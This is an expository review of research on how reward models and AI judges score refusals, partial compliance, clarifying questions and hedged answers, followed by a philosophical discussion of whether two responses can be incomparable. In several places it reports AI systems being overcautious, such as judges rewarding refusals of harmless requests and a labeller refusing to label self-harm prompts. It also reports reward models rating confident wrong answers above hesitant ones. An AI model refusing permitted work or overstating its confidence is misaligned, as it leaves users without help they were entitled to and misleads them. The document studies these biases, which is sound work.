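Besides asking people to rate the five strategies for risky requests, Zheng and colleagues had five widely used reward models and GPT-4o, as an AI judge, score responses that used each strategy. The models scored responses to all 45 of the study's neutral-looking queries and to 440 from CASE-Bench, a dataset of queries that look harmful but become harmless in the right context. Each query appeared three times, once alone, once with a benign motive, and once with a malicious one. Across the five strategies, that makes 7,275 scores per model.

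Stating a malicious motive changed the scores of most reward models. On the neutral-looking queries, it moved the top scores from full answers and partial compliance to direct refusals and refusals with reasons. But human participants rated the full answer highest even when their assigned motive was malicious. Part of this gap may arise because the participants were playing the person with the motive, whereas a reward model scores a response to someone who has announced it.

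On the CASE-Bench queries, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a model from the Tulu series ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while the other reward models ranked it lower. Two developers who trained the same language model with different reward models could therefore get opposite behaviour on these requests.

Reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the alternatives to a full answer, although users disliked it least. When the motive was malicious, several models ranked direct refusals first, although users disliked those most. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such scores partly explain why language models rarely use partial compliance. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on these scores.

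The low scores may also reflect quality, because GPT-4o was instructed to make the partially compliant responses vague or incomplete. A reward model that has learned to favour specific answers would score them lower whether or not withholding the details was right. A direct refusal doesn't attempt the task, so it can't look like a poor attempt in the same way.

### Contested and agreed pairs

A reward model could indicate uncertainty by giving two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this when annotators disagree, using about 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They tested several models they had trained themselves and, on MultiPref, two of the leading models at the time.

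The test measures how often a model's scores for the two responses are closer together in a strongly contested pair than in an agreed pair. A model that recognised disagreement perfectly would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so their scores were no closer together on contested pairs. Strongly contested pairs make up only about 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, so the margin of error is roughly 0.08 and most of these results are indistinguishable from chance.

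Training reward models on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote didn't make them better at identifying contested pairs. It made their predictions less decisive in general. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the favoured response fell from 79% to 67%. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained specifically to predict disagreement were better at identifying contested pairs.

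AI judges showed a similar pattern. The table shows the share of pairs in which a judge using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, picked a winner.

| Annotators' view of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

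The judge called more ties when annotators saw little difference between the responses, so its ties are somewhat informative. It did not call more ties when annotators strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would, but the judge was asked which response is better, and a person can answer that while knowing that others disagree. The verdict becomes a problem when developers use it to predict what users in general want.

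### Answers against refusals

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the judge favors answering or refusing on contested MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset. When one response answered and the other refused, the judge preferred the answer 68% of the time, preferred the refusal 18% of the time and scored a tie 13% of the time. They don't report how many pairs this covers, so the margin of error is unknown.

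The judge also had preferences among refusals. Refusals that proposed a solution beat those that did not by 74% to 22%, while refusals containing a flat statement of inability lost by 71% to 22%. Refusals that criticised the user's request or values won by 65% to 25%. Pasch suggested that Arena voters dislike ethical refusals because such refusals seem to judge the user, so the AI judge may be rewarding something that puts users off. Critical refusals may also be longer or more detailed, which these comparisons don't control for.

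Zhang and colleagues also examined WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores responses to real user prompts. They used one of their reward models to find the prompts likely to divide people most, then read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models answered and others refused, and the judge always scored the answer higher. With only 21 cases, this result is compatible with the judge favoring answers as little as about 84% of the time, and the 50 prompts are not a random sample.

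One of the most divisive prompts asked for a description of a person in a linked photograph, including hair colour and height. Gemini 1.5 declined, explained the privacy concern and suggested other ways to learn about the person. GPT-4 Turbo said only that it couldn't assist and offered to help with something else. The judge gave Gemini's refusal 7 out of 10 and GPT-4 Turbo's 3.

### Do AI judges favour refusals?

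Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. Pasch used the MT-Bench prompt described earlier to ask GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to choose between responses in the same Arena comparisons as the earlier study.

| Refusal and evaluator | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, users | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical, GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% |
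| Ethical, Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| Technical, users | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Technical, GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| Technical, Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when users did. Pasch calls this a moderation bias but doesn't claim that the users' verdicts are correct.

Some of the increase comes from the judges declaring fewer ties. Users called 41% of comparisons involving an ethical refusal a tie, and GPT-4o called 19% a tie. If that 22-point difference had split evenly between wins and losses, refusals would have won 19% and lost 62% of GPT-4o's comparisons. They won 31% and lost 50%, so the drop in ties doesn't explain about 12 points of the 23-point increase in their win rate.

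The same calculation predicts that technical refusals would win about 28% of the time and lose 58% when GPT-4o judges, very close to the actual 27% and 59%. Breaking ties can therefore explain how GPT-4o treats technical refusals, but not how it treats ethical ones. The calculation assumes that ties split evenly, but Pasch's regressions support the same conclusion. After adjusting for length and similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by about 20 points with both.

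Llama 3 70B showed a smaller bias. It penalised ethical refusals by 23 points, less than users did, but technical refusals by 29 points, more than users did.

Pasch's result is compatible with judges favouring answers. Leaving out ties, ethical refusals won 38% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 14% when users did, so GPT-4o also preferred the other response, but less strongly than users. Answers won every case in WildBench, but this doesn't require a strong preference either, because its judge scores responses separately and an answer that scores 8 beats a refusal that scores 7.

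Only Pasch reports human and AI verdicts on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues give no human win rate to compare with the judge's 68% to 18%. They also selected pairs on which annotators had disagreed, so the judge may have favoured answers more than those annotators did.

The prompts also differ. Anthropic's dataset consists largely of attempts to provoke harmful responses, whereas OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag most of the Arena prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Pasch's overall figures also include comparisons between two refusals, in which a refusal wins whenever the judge names a winner. GPT-4o's win rate for refusals against actual answers is therefore probably below 31%. The users' rate fell when Pasch excluded these comparisons. The claim that judges prefer answers less strongly than users do is well supported for these two judges on Arena but untested on the other prompts.

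Pasch suspects that safety training leads AI judges to reward refusals like the ones developers wanted them to give, though the study couldn't observe that training. Another possible cause is that an AI judge has no use for the answer, whereas Arena visitors wanted their own requests fulfilled. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasiveness in Anthropic's work had no use for the answers either.

### Clarifying questions and uncertainty

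Zhang and colleagues compared clarifying questions with responses that cover several readings of an ambiguous request. They used underspecified prompts from the dataset behind Ai2's work on noncompliance, with responses from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. An AI judge scored the responses covering several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average and the clarifying questions 6.94. The paper again gives no sample sizes. The scores are also averages over separate responses, so some of the gap could be because models asked questions about the harder prompts.

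In the WildBench check, a model asked for clarification on six of the underspecified prompts and lost on five of them. With only six cases, the true share of losses could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The losses are unsurprising, because the judge saw only the first response. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with general-purpose judges from 2026.

Pasch's technical refusals are the closest evidence on abstentions, since many of them cite the model's lack of information. Once ties are accounted for, neither judge was more lenient toward them than users were. Direct tests of how reward models score "I don't know" are harder to find, but several studies have examined answers that express doubt.

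In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements that expressed uncertainty an average of −1.86. The human annotators who produced the preference data also tended to reject uncertain wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses and found that reward models favoured the versions with higher confidence scores, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair.

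The bias has survived into newer models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared "The answer is…" with the same answer after an admission of not being entirely sure. For a model that can do the task, they propose this order of rewards:

right answer ≥ right answer with doubt ≥ wrong answer with doubt ≥ wrong answer

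All five models reversed the last step, scoring a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one. Their accuracy in choosing a right answer over a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer expressed doubt. An abstention goes further than hedging because it gives no answer, so these results suggest a penalty for abstaining but don't measure it.

Fein and colleagues could largely correct the bias without retraining. They found the direction in a model's internal activations that separates hesitant answers from confident ones, then removed that component before the model computed its score. If h is the activation and p the direction, the corrected activation is

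h′ = h − (p · h)p

After this change, each model favoured confident wording on questions where it had ranked the right answer first and hesitant wording where it had ranked a wrong answer first. The models therefore contained some information about their own reliability that the bias had hidden.

Length bias has changed more. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating training data to remove the old bias. A response that covers several readings is usually longer than a clarifying question, so whether its length helps may depend on the reward model.

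### Newer reward models and refusals

Recent reward models seem to handle refusals well on the safety part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). This part has 450 prompts, each with one response that does not comply and three that do. The model must score the noncompliant response highest, which it would do 25% of the time by chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading model that Fein and colleagues tested, succeeded on 96.7% of the prompts. Among AI judges, Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.1%.

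However, a model that favoured refusals on every prompt would score 100%. A model may also be able to pick the correct response by its wording. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for shortcuts, found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly identified the correct response in this part of the benchmark. A high score shows that a model prefers refusals to harmful answers, but not that it can tell when a refusal is unnecessary.

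A model's score on the benchmark also does little to predict how it will rank strategies elsewhere. QRM-Gemma-2-27B got 95.8%, but it was one of the two models that ranked full answers first on CASE-Bench in Zheng and colleagues' study. The two results need not conflict, because GPT-4o wrote those full answers under instructions to maintain ethical standards, so many of them may have been harmless responses to alarming questions.

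### Rules that decide the winner in advance

Several recent projects use more than a general preference score to decide which strategy to reward. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score from the leading Skywork model with GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the response is a refusal. A refusal then loses reward even if the Skywork model scores it highly.

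The definition of a refusal matters most for partial compliance. One of the judge prompts in that paper checks for phrases that directly decline, so a vague answer with no such phrase would not count as a refusal. The rubric in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) would count the same answer as a refusal because it includes responses that seem helpful but withhold the core information.

*WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from users' reactions in real conversations, has an AI model check whether each refusal was justified. The model is instructed to treat refusing a harmful or sensitive request as correct and refusing a safe one as a mistake. The fireworks prompt has to go into one of these two groups, although it could belong to either.

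Rubrics for clarifying questions can be just as decisive. In *SpeakRL* (2025), part of the reward comes from a judge that gives 1 for a good clarifying question and 0 for a poor one or none. On this part of the reward, "Do you mean soccer or the NFL?" scores higher than any answer to the football prompt, including one that correctly guesses what the user meant.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a fixed rule for abstentions instead of a learned reward. The rule is a rescaled version of the penalty for wrong answers described earlier. Each request comes with a confidence threshold, which determines how heavily a mistake is penalized.

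Such rules make the value of each strategy explicit, but someone still has to choose those values, and the choice can affect which model looks best. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether 17 models acting as agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out. Its judge accepts a refusal, a clarifying question or a warning about the problem as equally valid. An agent that takes no action and says nothing gets no credit, because silence leaves the user with nothing to act on. Giving silence full credit would raise Kimi K2.5's main score by 24.1 percentage points and noticeably reorder the ranking.

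### Audits of AI-written labels

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, examined how AI models arrive at the preference labels they write for training. They had Llama 3.3 70B record features of each prompt and response, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules then turned these features into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

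1. Helpful answer
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful answer

The same model also judged the responses directly. On 443 pairs, its direct labels matched the rule-based ones 350 times and reversed them 93 times (21%). This figure measures disagreement rather than error, because neither set of labels is ground truth. One model can therefore produce opposite labels depending on whether it gives an overall verdict or answers narrower questions.

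An earlier version of the procedure showed the model each response while it described the prompt. In 291 of 481 pairs, the model described the same prompt differently depending on which response it saw. For the fireworks prompt, a labeller might notice the request for instructions when reading o3's circuit and overlook it when reading GPT-5's refusal. The labeller would then judge the two responses against different accounts of what the user wanted. Using a single description for both responses reversed 65 of the 465 labels that Lyu and Rahmani kept.

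These differences carried over into training. A Gemma 4 model refused 45.6% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones when trained on the direct labels, and 40.5% when trained on rule-based labels with a single description of each prompt. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts in both cases. But the rule-based method had selected the pairs, so the experiment isn't a fair comparison of the two labelling methods.

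If a request on a sensitive topic asks how to do something, the rules count any response that gives useful information without refusing as a harmful answer, even if the information is safe. A careful, general reply to the fireworks prompt could therefore rank last, below an unexplained refusal. The labeller also failed to produce usable labels for eight of the 200 prompts in a test set. All eight were harmful prompts about self-harm, and the labeller responded with refusals or messages of support.

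Other audits find that AI labels are least reliable on borderline cases. When Oesterling and colleagues compared AI labellers on BeaverTails, each pair of labellers gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with those of 18 human annotators (kappa = 0.64), and many of the disagreements were over borderline responses.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) had one person check an AI judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on 93 of 100 randomly chosen responses, but on only 15 of 25 chosen from categories that are harder to tell apart. The judge reported high confidence on all of them, so its reported confidence was no help in finding the labels that needed a human check.

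Asking a judge the same question twice may not reveal a bias. Lyu and Rahmani cite Norman and colleagues (2026), who found that two judges in commercial use gave almost the same verdicts when asked again but were strongly influenced by the order of the responses.

A judge's verdicts can also fail to form a consistent ranking. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge compared four responses to a harmless request involving a set of files. One response used the files, one refused, and two answered without consulting them. The judge preferred the file-based answer to the refusal. It also preferred the refusal to both of the other answers, despite instructions to favour helpful responses in borderline cases. Yet it called the file-based answer and one of those other two answers a tie.

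No set of scores can reproduce these verdicts. If the answer based on the files scores higher than the refusal, and the refusal scores higher than the other answer, the two answers cannot have equal scores. The training method handles this by counting wins, with half a point for each tie. The answer based on the files gets 2.5 points, the refusal gets 2, and the other answer gets only 1, even though it tied with the first.

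## Can two strategies be incomparable in value?

A reward model ranks a refusal against an answer even if neither is better. Philosophers have long asked whether some options cannot be ranked against each other, usually using examples such as careers, works of art and moral duties. Their arguments also apply to pairs of responses, though probably to fewer pairs than one might expect.

### Values without a common unit

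Values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them both. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side. Helpfulness and safety may be incommensurable. Yuan and colleagues scored each from 0 to 1 so that they could multiply the scores, but scoring two things doesn't show that they share a unit.

Incomparability is a relation between options, such as two responses. On the usual definition, they are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options can sometimes be ranked even if their values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. For example, no unit measures both justice and mercy, but a just policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic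 warden's merciful decision to let one driver off. This distinction is easy to miss because some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably.

Suppose someone with a burnt hand asks a chatbot how long to hold it under cold water. Answering helps a great deal and carries almost no risk, while refusing avoids that small risk but may leave the person with a worse burn. Answering is better, even though nobody has a common unit for measuring helpfulness and safety. Two options can therefore be ranked without a common unit of value, although any two that can't be ranked at all must lack one.

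### Better in what respect?

One thing can be better than another only in some respect, called the *covering value*. Chang (2002) points out in *The Possibility of Parity* that "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete until we know whether the speaker means better at chess, at spelling or in creativity. For the fireworks prompt, o3's circuit is better as an explanation of how to fire a charge, and GPT-5's refusal is better at keeping the details from an attacker. These claims don't conflict, because they have different covering values.

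A covering value can be just a list. "Goodness as a career" might mean only salary, interest, colleagues and time for family, taken together. "Overall quality" in an annotator's instructions often seems to be such a list, with no guidance on how much each item counts.

A covering value also has to apply to both options. In Chang's example, the number four and beauty can't be compared for tastiness because neither can have a taste. Similarly, "Do you mean soccer or the NFL?" makes no claim about anyone's salary, so it is neither more nor less accurate than "Joe Burrow". An annotator who has to choose the more accurate of the two will judge something else. That is a fault in the instructions, and it doesn't show that the responses are incomparable in any respect that matters.

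### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for incomparability starts from a hard choice. In Chang's version, someone is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, and neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it would be surprising if that made it better than the career in philosophy. If the two careers had been exactly equal, though, any improvement to one would have made it the better career.

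In general form, with the covering value fixed throughout:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. By steps 2 and 3, A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

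Let A be o3's circuit for the fireworks prompt, B be GPT-5's refusal, and the covering value be the good of everyone affected. Suppose that neither response is better. Let A+ be o3's response without a paragraph that repeats an earlier one. A+ is better than A because it gives the same information in less time. If A and B were equally good, A+ would therefore be better than B. Yet someone who could not choose between A and B would hardly choose the circuit just because it was a paragraph shorter. So if neither response was better to begin with, they were not equally good either.

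The improvement has to make the response better by the chosen covering value. A clearer wiring diagram would be a poor example, because it would help an attacker as well as a hobbyist and might make the response worse overall. The improvement also has to be large enough to notice. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) compares lemon sorbet with apple pie and suggests adding a second dollop of cream to the pie if the first makes too little difference.

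The argument relies on the first premise, and many readers will think one of the fireworks responses is clearly better. For them, this pair is not an example. But if all three premises are true of any pair, then "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every case.

### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about what is going on when the premises seem true. The table applies their four main explanations to the fireworks pair.

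| Explanation | How the responses compare | Why the shorter version doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we can't tell which | The improvement is small compared with our uncertainty |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that one is better | The improved answer is still a borderline case |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds | No rate of exchange connects the gain to what the refusal offers |
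| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal, but they are comparable in a fourth way | The difference between them is one that a small gain doesn't tip |

### Ignorance

Suppose two opaque jars each hold several hundred coins, and an onlooker can't tell which holds more. Adding a coin to the first jar gives it more than it had before, but the onlooker still can't say that it holds more than the second. These judgements match those in the small-improvement argument, yet the jars are comparable because either one holds more coins or they hold the same number. Perhaps careers and responses are also comparable, but their value is harder to measure.

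Some philosophers argue that language rules out incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists Donald Regan and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) among those who take this kind of view. One way to defend it is to claim that, as a matter of logic, at least one of any two things is at least as good as the other.

Chang's main reply uses cases in which nothing seems hidden. People are normally the authority on which of two drinks tastes better to them at the moment. Someone might judge that neither a sharp coffee nor a fragrant tea tastes better than the other, and judge the same after the tea is made slightly more fragrant. It is hard to see what fact they could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee may be fading by the time the person tastes the tea, so Chang also uses an example of two dresses seen side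 by side.

This reply applies to few of the cases that matter for chatbots. An annotator may have this authority over which of two goldfish poems they enjoy more, but not over which fireworks response does more good.

For other cases, Chang imagines a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work in depth and concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence that neither is more talented, and hasn't merely failed to find a winner. The committee doesn't need to be certain. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) compares such judgements to a commuter's confidence that the kitchen lights are off, which can be high enough to justify not going back to check. Higher stakes require more confidence, so the commuter would need to be surer about a gas stove. Few annotators could be that confident about how many people would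 misuse a firing circuit.

Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. She varies the salary of a legal career a dollar at a time, from so low that the career is worse than the one in philosophy to so high that it is better. She assumes that a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, so at some salary the legal career must be neither better nor worse. It can't be equally good at that salary, because then adding 50 cents would make it better and subtracting 50 cents would make it worse, and a single dollar would separate a worse career from a better one, contrary to the assumption.

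Someone who believes in a hidden ranking will reject the assumption. If an exact ranking exists, some particular dollar changes which option ranks higher, even if nobody could ever find out which dollar. So ignorance remains a possible explanation, and it is most plausible where a comparison depends on risks that nobody has measured.

### Vagueness

John Broome argues that hard comparisons are borderline cases, like the question of whether a reddish orange is redder than a slightly purple red. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French forces in Britain. Leaving would definitely be better if the journey was easy and his help was likely to matter, and staying would definitely be better if he would probably die on the way. In some cases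 between these extremes, neither choice is definitely better, and Broome thinks this is only because the word "better" is vague.

The fireworks pair can be arranged in the same way. Refusing would clearly be better if one in ten people who sent the prompt planned an attack, and answering would clearly be better if one in a billion did. At some rates in between, people may be unable to say which is better even if they know the rate.

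On a standard account of vagueness, a vague word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and a claim using that word is definitely true if it is true under all of them. Guesses and abstentions illustrate how this produces the small-improvement pattern. As before, a guess that is right with probability q is worth (1 + L)q − L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and abstaining is worth 0. Suppose that for some medical question any L from 3 to 9 is reasonable, and no single value in that range is the correct one.

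| Chance that the guess is right | Value if L = 3 | Value if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 81% | 0.24 | −0.90 |

The 81% guess is better than the 80% guess whatever L is. But each guess is better than abstaining at one end of L's range and worse at the other, so neither is definitely better or worse than abstaining. On this account, one of the three usual relations always holds, but which one depends on how we make "better" precise. The small-improvement argument then fails because its first and third premises are not definitely true.

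Broome's original argument for the vagueness view relied on a *collapsing principle*. On this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y might count as better than X, then Y has the advantage and is therefore definitely better. Broome now accepts a counterexample by the philosopher Luke Elson, who as a holidaymaker prefers any large country to any country that isn't large and has no other preferences about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might count as better than Ireland. The principle therefore makes France definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

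Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he relies more on another argument. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain to stay, and the next day leaves by a more dangerous one. If staying is neither better nor worse than either journey, both choices look permissible, yet he ends up with something worse than an option he rejected. Broome argues that to explain what went wrong, we need to be able to say that the safer journey compares more favourably with staying than the dangerous one does. We can say this if "better" is vague, because the safer journey is better than staying on more of the ways of making "better" precise. Broome accepts that defenders of incomparability could also account for such degrees, but only with extra assumptions. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson also defends the vagueness view, without using the collapsing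 principle.

Chang's chief objection is that we settle borderline cases differently from hard choices. If Herbert is borderline bald and we have to classify him for no particular purpose, we can flip a coin, and someone whose coin lands the other way doesn't really disagree with us. But if two people disagree about whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy, they can't settle it by flipping a coin, though they can offer each other reasons, including reasons to give one consideration more weight.

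Disputes about refusals seem closer to the second kind. Someone who thinks a wrong medical answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good will usually defend that figure rather than treat it as a convention. This counts against attributing the range of L merely to loose language. It doesn't refute every form of the vagueness view, since Chang allows that some kind of vagueness could have borderline cases that stay open to argument. But Chang thought nobody had yet explained how that would work.

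### Incomparability and parity

Raz takes the judgements in the small-improvement argument at face value. A legal career and a career as a clarinettist may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A person can use reason to rule out bad careers, but simply has to choose among the rest. This is the simplest explanation, since it requires neither hidden facts nor a special account of the word "better".

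The main difficulty for the view that some options are incomparable is explaining how choosing between them can be rational. People deliberate for months about careers and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to choose one. Raz suggests that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, someone can rationally take the pear because they want it. In *Hard Choices*, Chang objects that if wanting the pear is a reason, it should have counted in the original comparison, and the pear might then have been better. If it isn't a reason, it can't justify the choice. Defenders of Raz can reply that a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, a standard that economists such as Amartya Sen have also proposed. By that standard, if refusing and answering are incomparable, a developer could justifiably train a model to do either.

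Chang's own explanation is that such options are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good". She therefore rejects the usual definition of "incomparable" and reserves the word for options with no positive relation between them.

To show that the usual definition might leave something out, Chang imagines a person who recognises only "better" and "worse". This person would call two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable in taste. We would say they have overlooked equality, and we may have overlooked parity in the same way.

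Chang describes parity in terms of the difference between two options. If one is better, the difference has a size and favours one side, and if they are equally good, the difference is zero. Chang argues that lemon sorbet and apple pie differ more in tastiness than the sorbet differs from itself, so the difference is not zero, yet it favours neither. A parity theorist could say that o3's circuit and GPT-5's refusal also differ a great deal in value without either being better.

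In *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, Boot (2008) argues that the distinction between parity and incomparability doesn't help someone who has to choose. Whether two careers are on a par or incomparable, the reasons for one don't outweigh the reasons for the other. Chang answers that people can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. That may be true of someone choosing a career, but it would be odd if an annotator could make one response better by committing to it. Parity and incomparability have much the same consequence for preference labels, which is that "refusal chosen" may correctly record the choice even though the refusal wasn't better.

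### The chaining argument

Chang needs a reason to think that the options in a hard choice are comparable after all, and the *chaining argument* is meant to provide one. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Then imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect.

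1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
2. A small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before.
3. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo.
4. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth one must.

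We could build a similar chain by starting with o3's circuit and garbling one more sentence at each step. The chain would end in a page of nonsense that is plainly worse than GPT-5's refusal, which at least points to safety standards.

The argument depends mainly on its second step, that no small change can turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares this step to the old fallacy that a person with £1 million is not rich, because a person with £1 is not rich and an extra £1 never makes anyone rich. That reasoning fails because "rich" has a blurred boundary. Elson thinks that Chang faces a dilemma. If "comparable with Mozart" also has a blurred boundary, the chaining argument may commit the same fallacy. If the boundary is sharp, some small change does make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, which Chang denies without proof.

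Chang anticipated the first half of this dilemma and replied that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case. But Elson points out that they could be a clear case of incomparability even if the boundary is blurred elsewhere in the series, just as a millionaire is clearly rich. Andersson reaches a similar conclusion in *Parity and Comparability* (2016), arguing that the second step may beg the question and would leave very little room for incomparability anywhere.

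Boot explains why a small change might matter after all. Suppose career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse than B in both respects, so comparing them requires no trade-off. If C's salary score then rises a point at a time, once it passes 5, C pays better than B but still has a worse environment, so comparing them requires a trade-off. Defenders of incomparability dispute whether anyone can make that trade-off, and the easy comparison at the start doesn't help settle the question.

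The same thing happens with the garbled circuit. The refusal is more useful than a page of nonsense and no less safe. As the sentences become readable again, the response at some point becomes both more useful and more dangerous than the refusal.

Chang accepts that the second step has exceptions. Suppose we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, so we use what economists call the *Pareto rule*, under which an outcome is better only if someone gains and nobody loses. If you score 10 and I score 9 in one outcome, and we swap scores in the other, neither outcome is better under this rule. But if your score in the second outcome rises from 9 to 10, that outcome becomes better than the first. Chang therefore limits the argument to cases in which people can balance the relevant considerations against each other. Someone who thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable will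 deny that people can do this when comparing them. The chaining argument therefore doesn't establish parity, although Elson notes that its failure doesn't show that parity is false.

### Which pairs are real candidates?

Two strategies can look incomparable when someone is only missing a fact. As the earlier calculation showed, whether to guess which sport a user means by "football" or ask depends on how many people mean each sport and how bad a wrong answer or a delay would be for them. These considerations all fall under one covering value, getting users the answer they want without wasting their time. Someone who can't choose between guessing and asking probably just needs better estimates.

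Facts about the user would also settle many versions of the fireworks pair, but the model usually can't find out who is asking, so in effect it chooses a policy for everyone who sends that prompt. Then the relevant facts, which are hard to discover, are how many of those people mean harm and how much the circuit would add to what they could find elsewhere.

Other pairs look incomparable because nobody has said what "better" means. One annotator may choose o3's circuit because it does more for the user, another may choose GPT-5's refusal because it is safer for strangers, and both may be right. If the instructions named one covering value, the annotators might agree without changing any of their views.

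A conflict can remain even when the facts and the covering value are fixed. In one hypothetical case, 100,000 people send the fireworks prompt. A full answer saves 99,999 of them an hour's work each and enables one to seriously injure a stranger who would otherwise have been safe. The covering value is the good of everyone affected. Some people will immediately say that the refusal is better, or that the answer is. Others may find that neither is better, even with all this information. Raising the time saved per person from 60 minutes to 61 might not change their minds.

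The conflict can also arise when only one person is affected. Suppose a healthy adult asks how to fast for ten days, knows there is a small chance of serious harm, and wants to go ahead. Answering respects that person's decision, but refusing may protect their health. Even with more information about the user, the annotator might still not know which matters more.

The best candidates for incomparability or parity are pairs in which each response clearly does better by one important value, and neither does so much better that the other value hardly counts. Such pairs seem to be more common among refusals than among clarifying questions. When a model asks what the user meant, the stakes are mainly the user's time and the accuracy of the answer, which people trade against each other every day.

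### Would a single covering value rank every pair?

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by always asking which response has the greater expected benefit for everyone affected. Let m be the share of people who would use the answer to cause an injury that wouldn't otherwise happen. Let b be the benefit to each of the others and h the harm of one injury. If a refusal counts as zero, the answer is better when

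(1 − m)b > mh, or equivalently (1 − m)/m > h/b

With one harmful user in 100,000, the left-hand side of the second form is 99,999. The answer is better if an injury is 50,000 times as bad as saving an hour is good, and the refusal is better if it is 200,000 times as bad. With any exact ratio, every pair of responses can be compared, though some will tie. The proposal is appealing because societies already make such trade-offs, as when they set speed limits, and a developer who refuses to state a ratio will still have a policy that favours one side.

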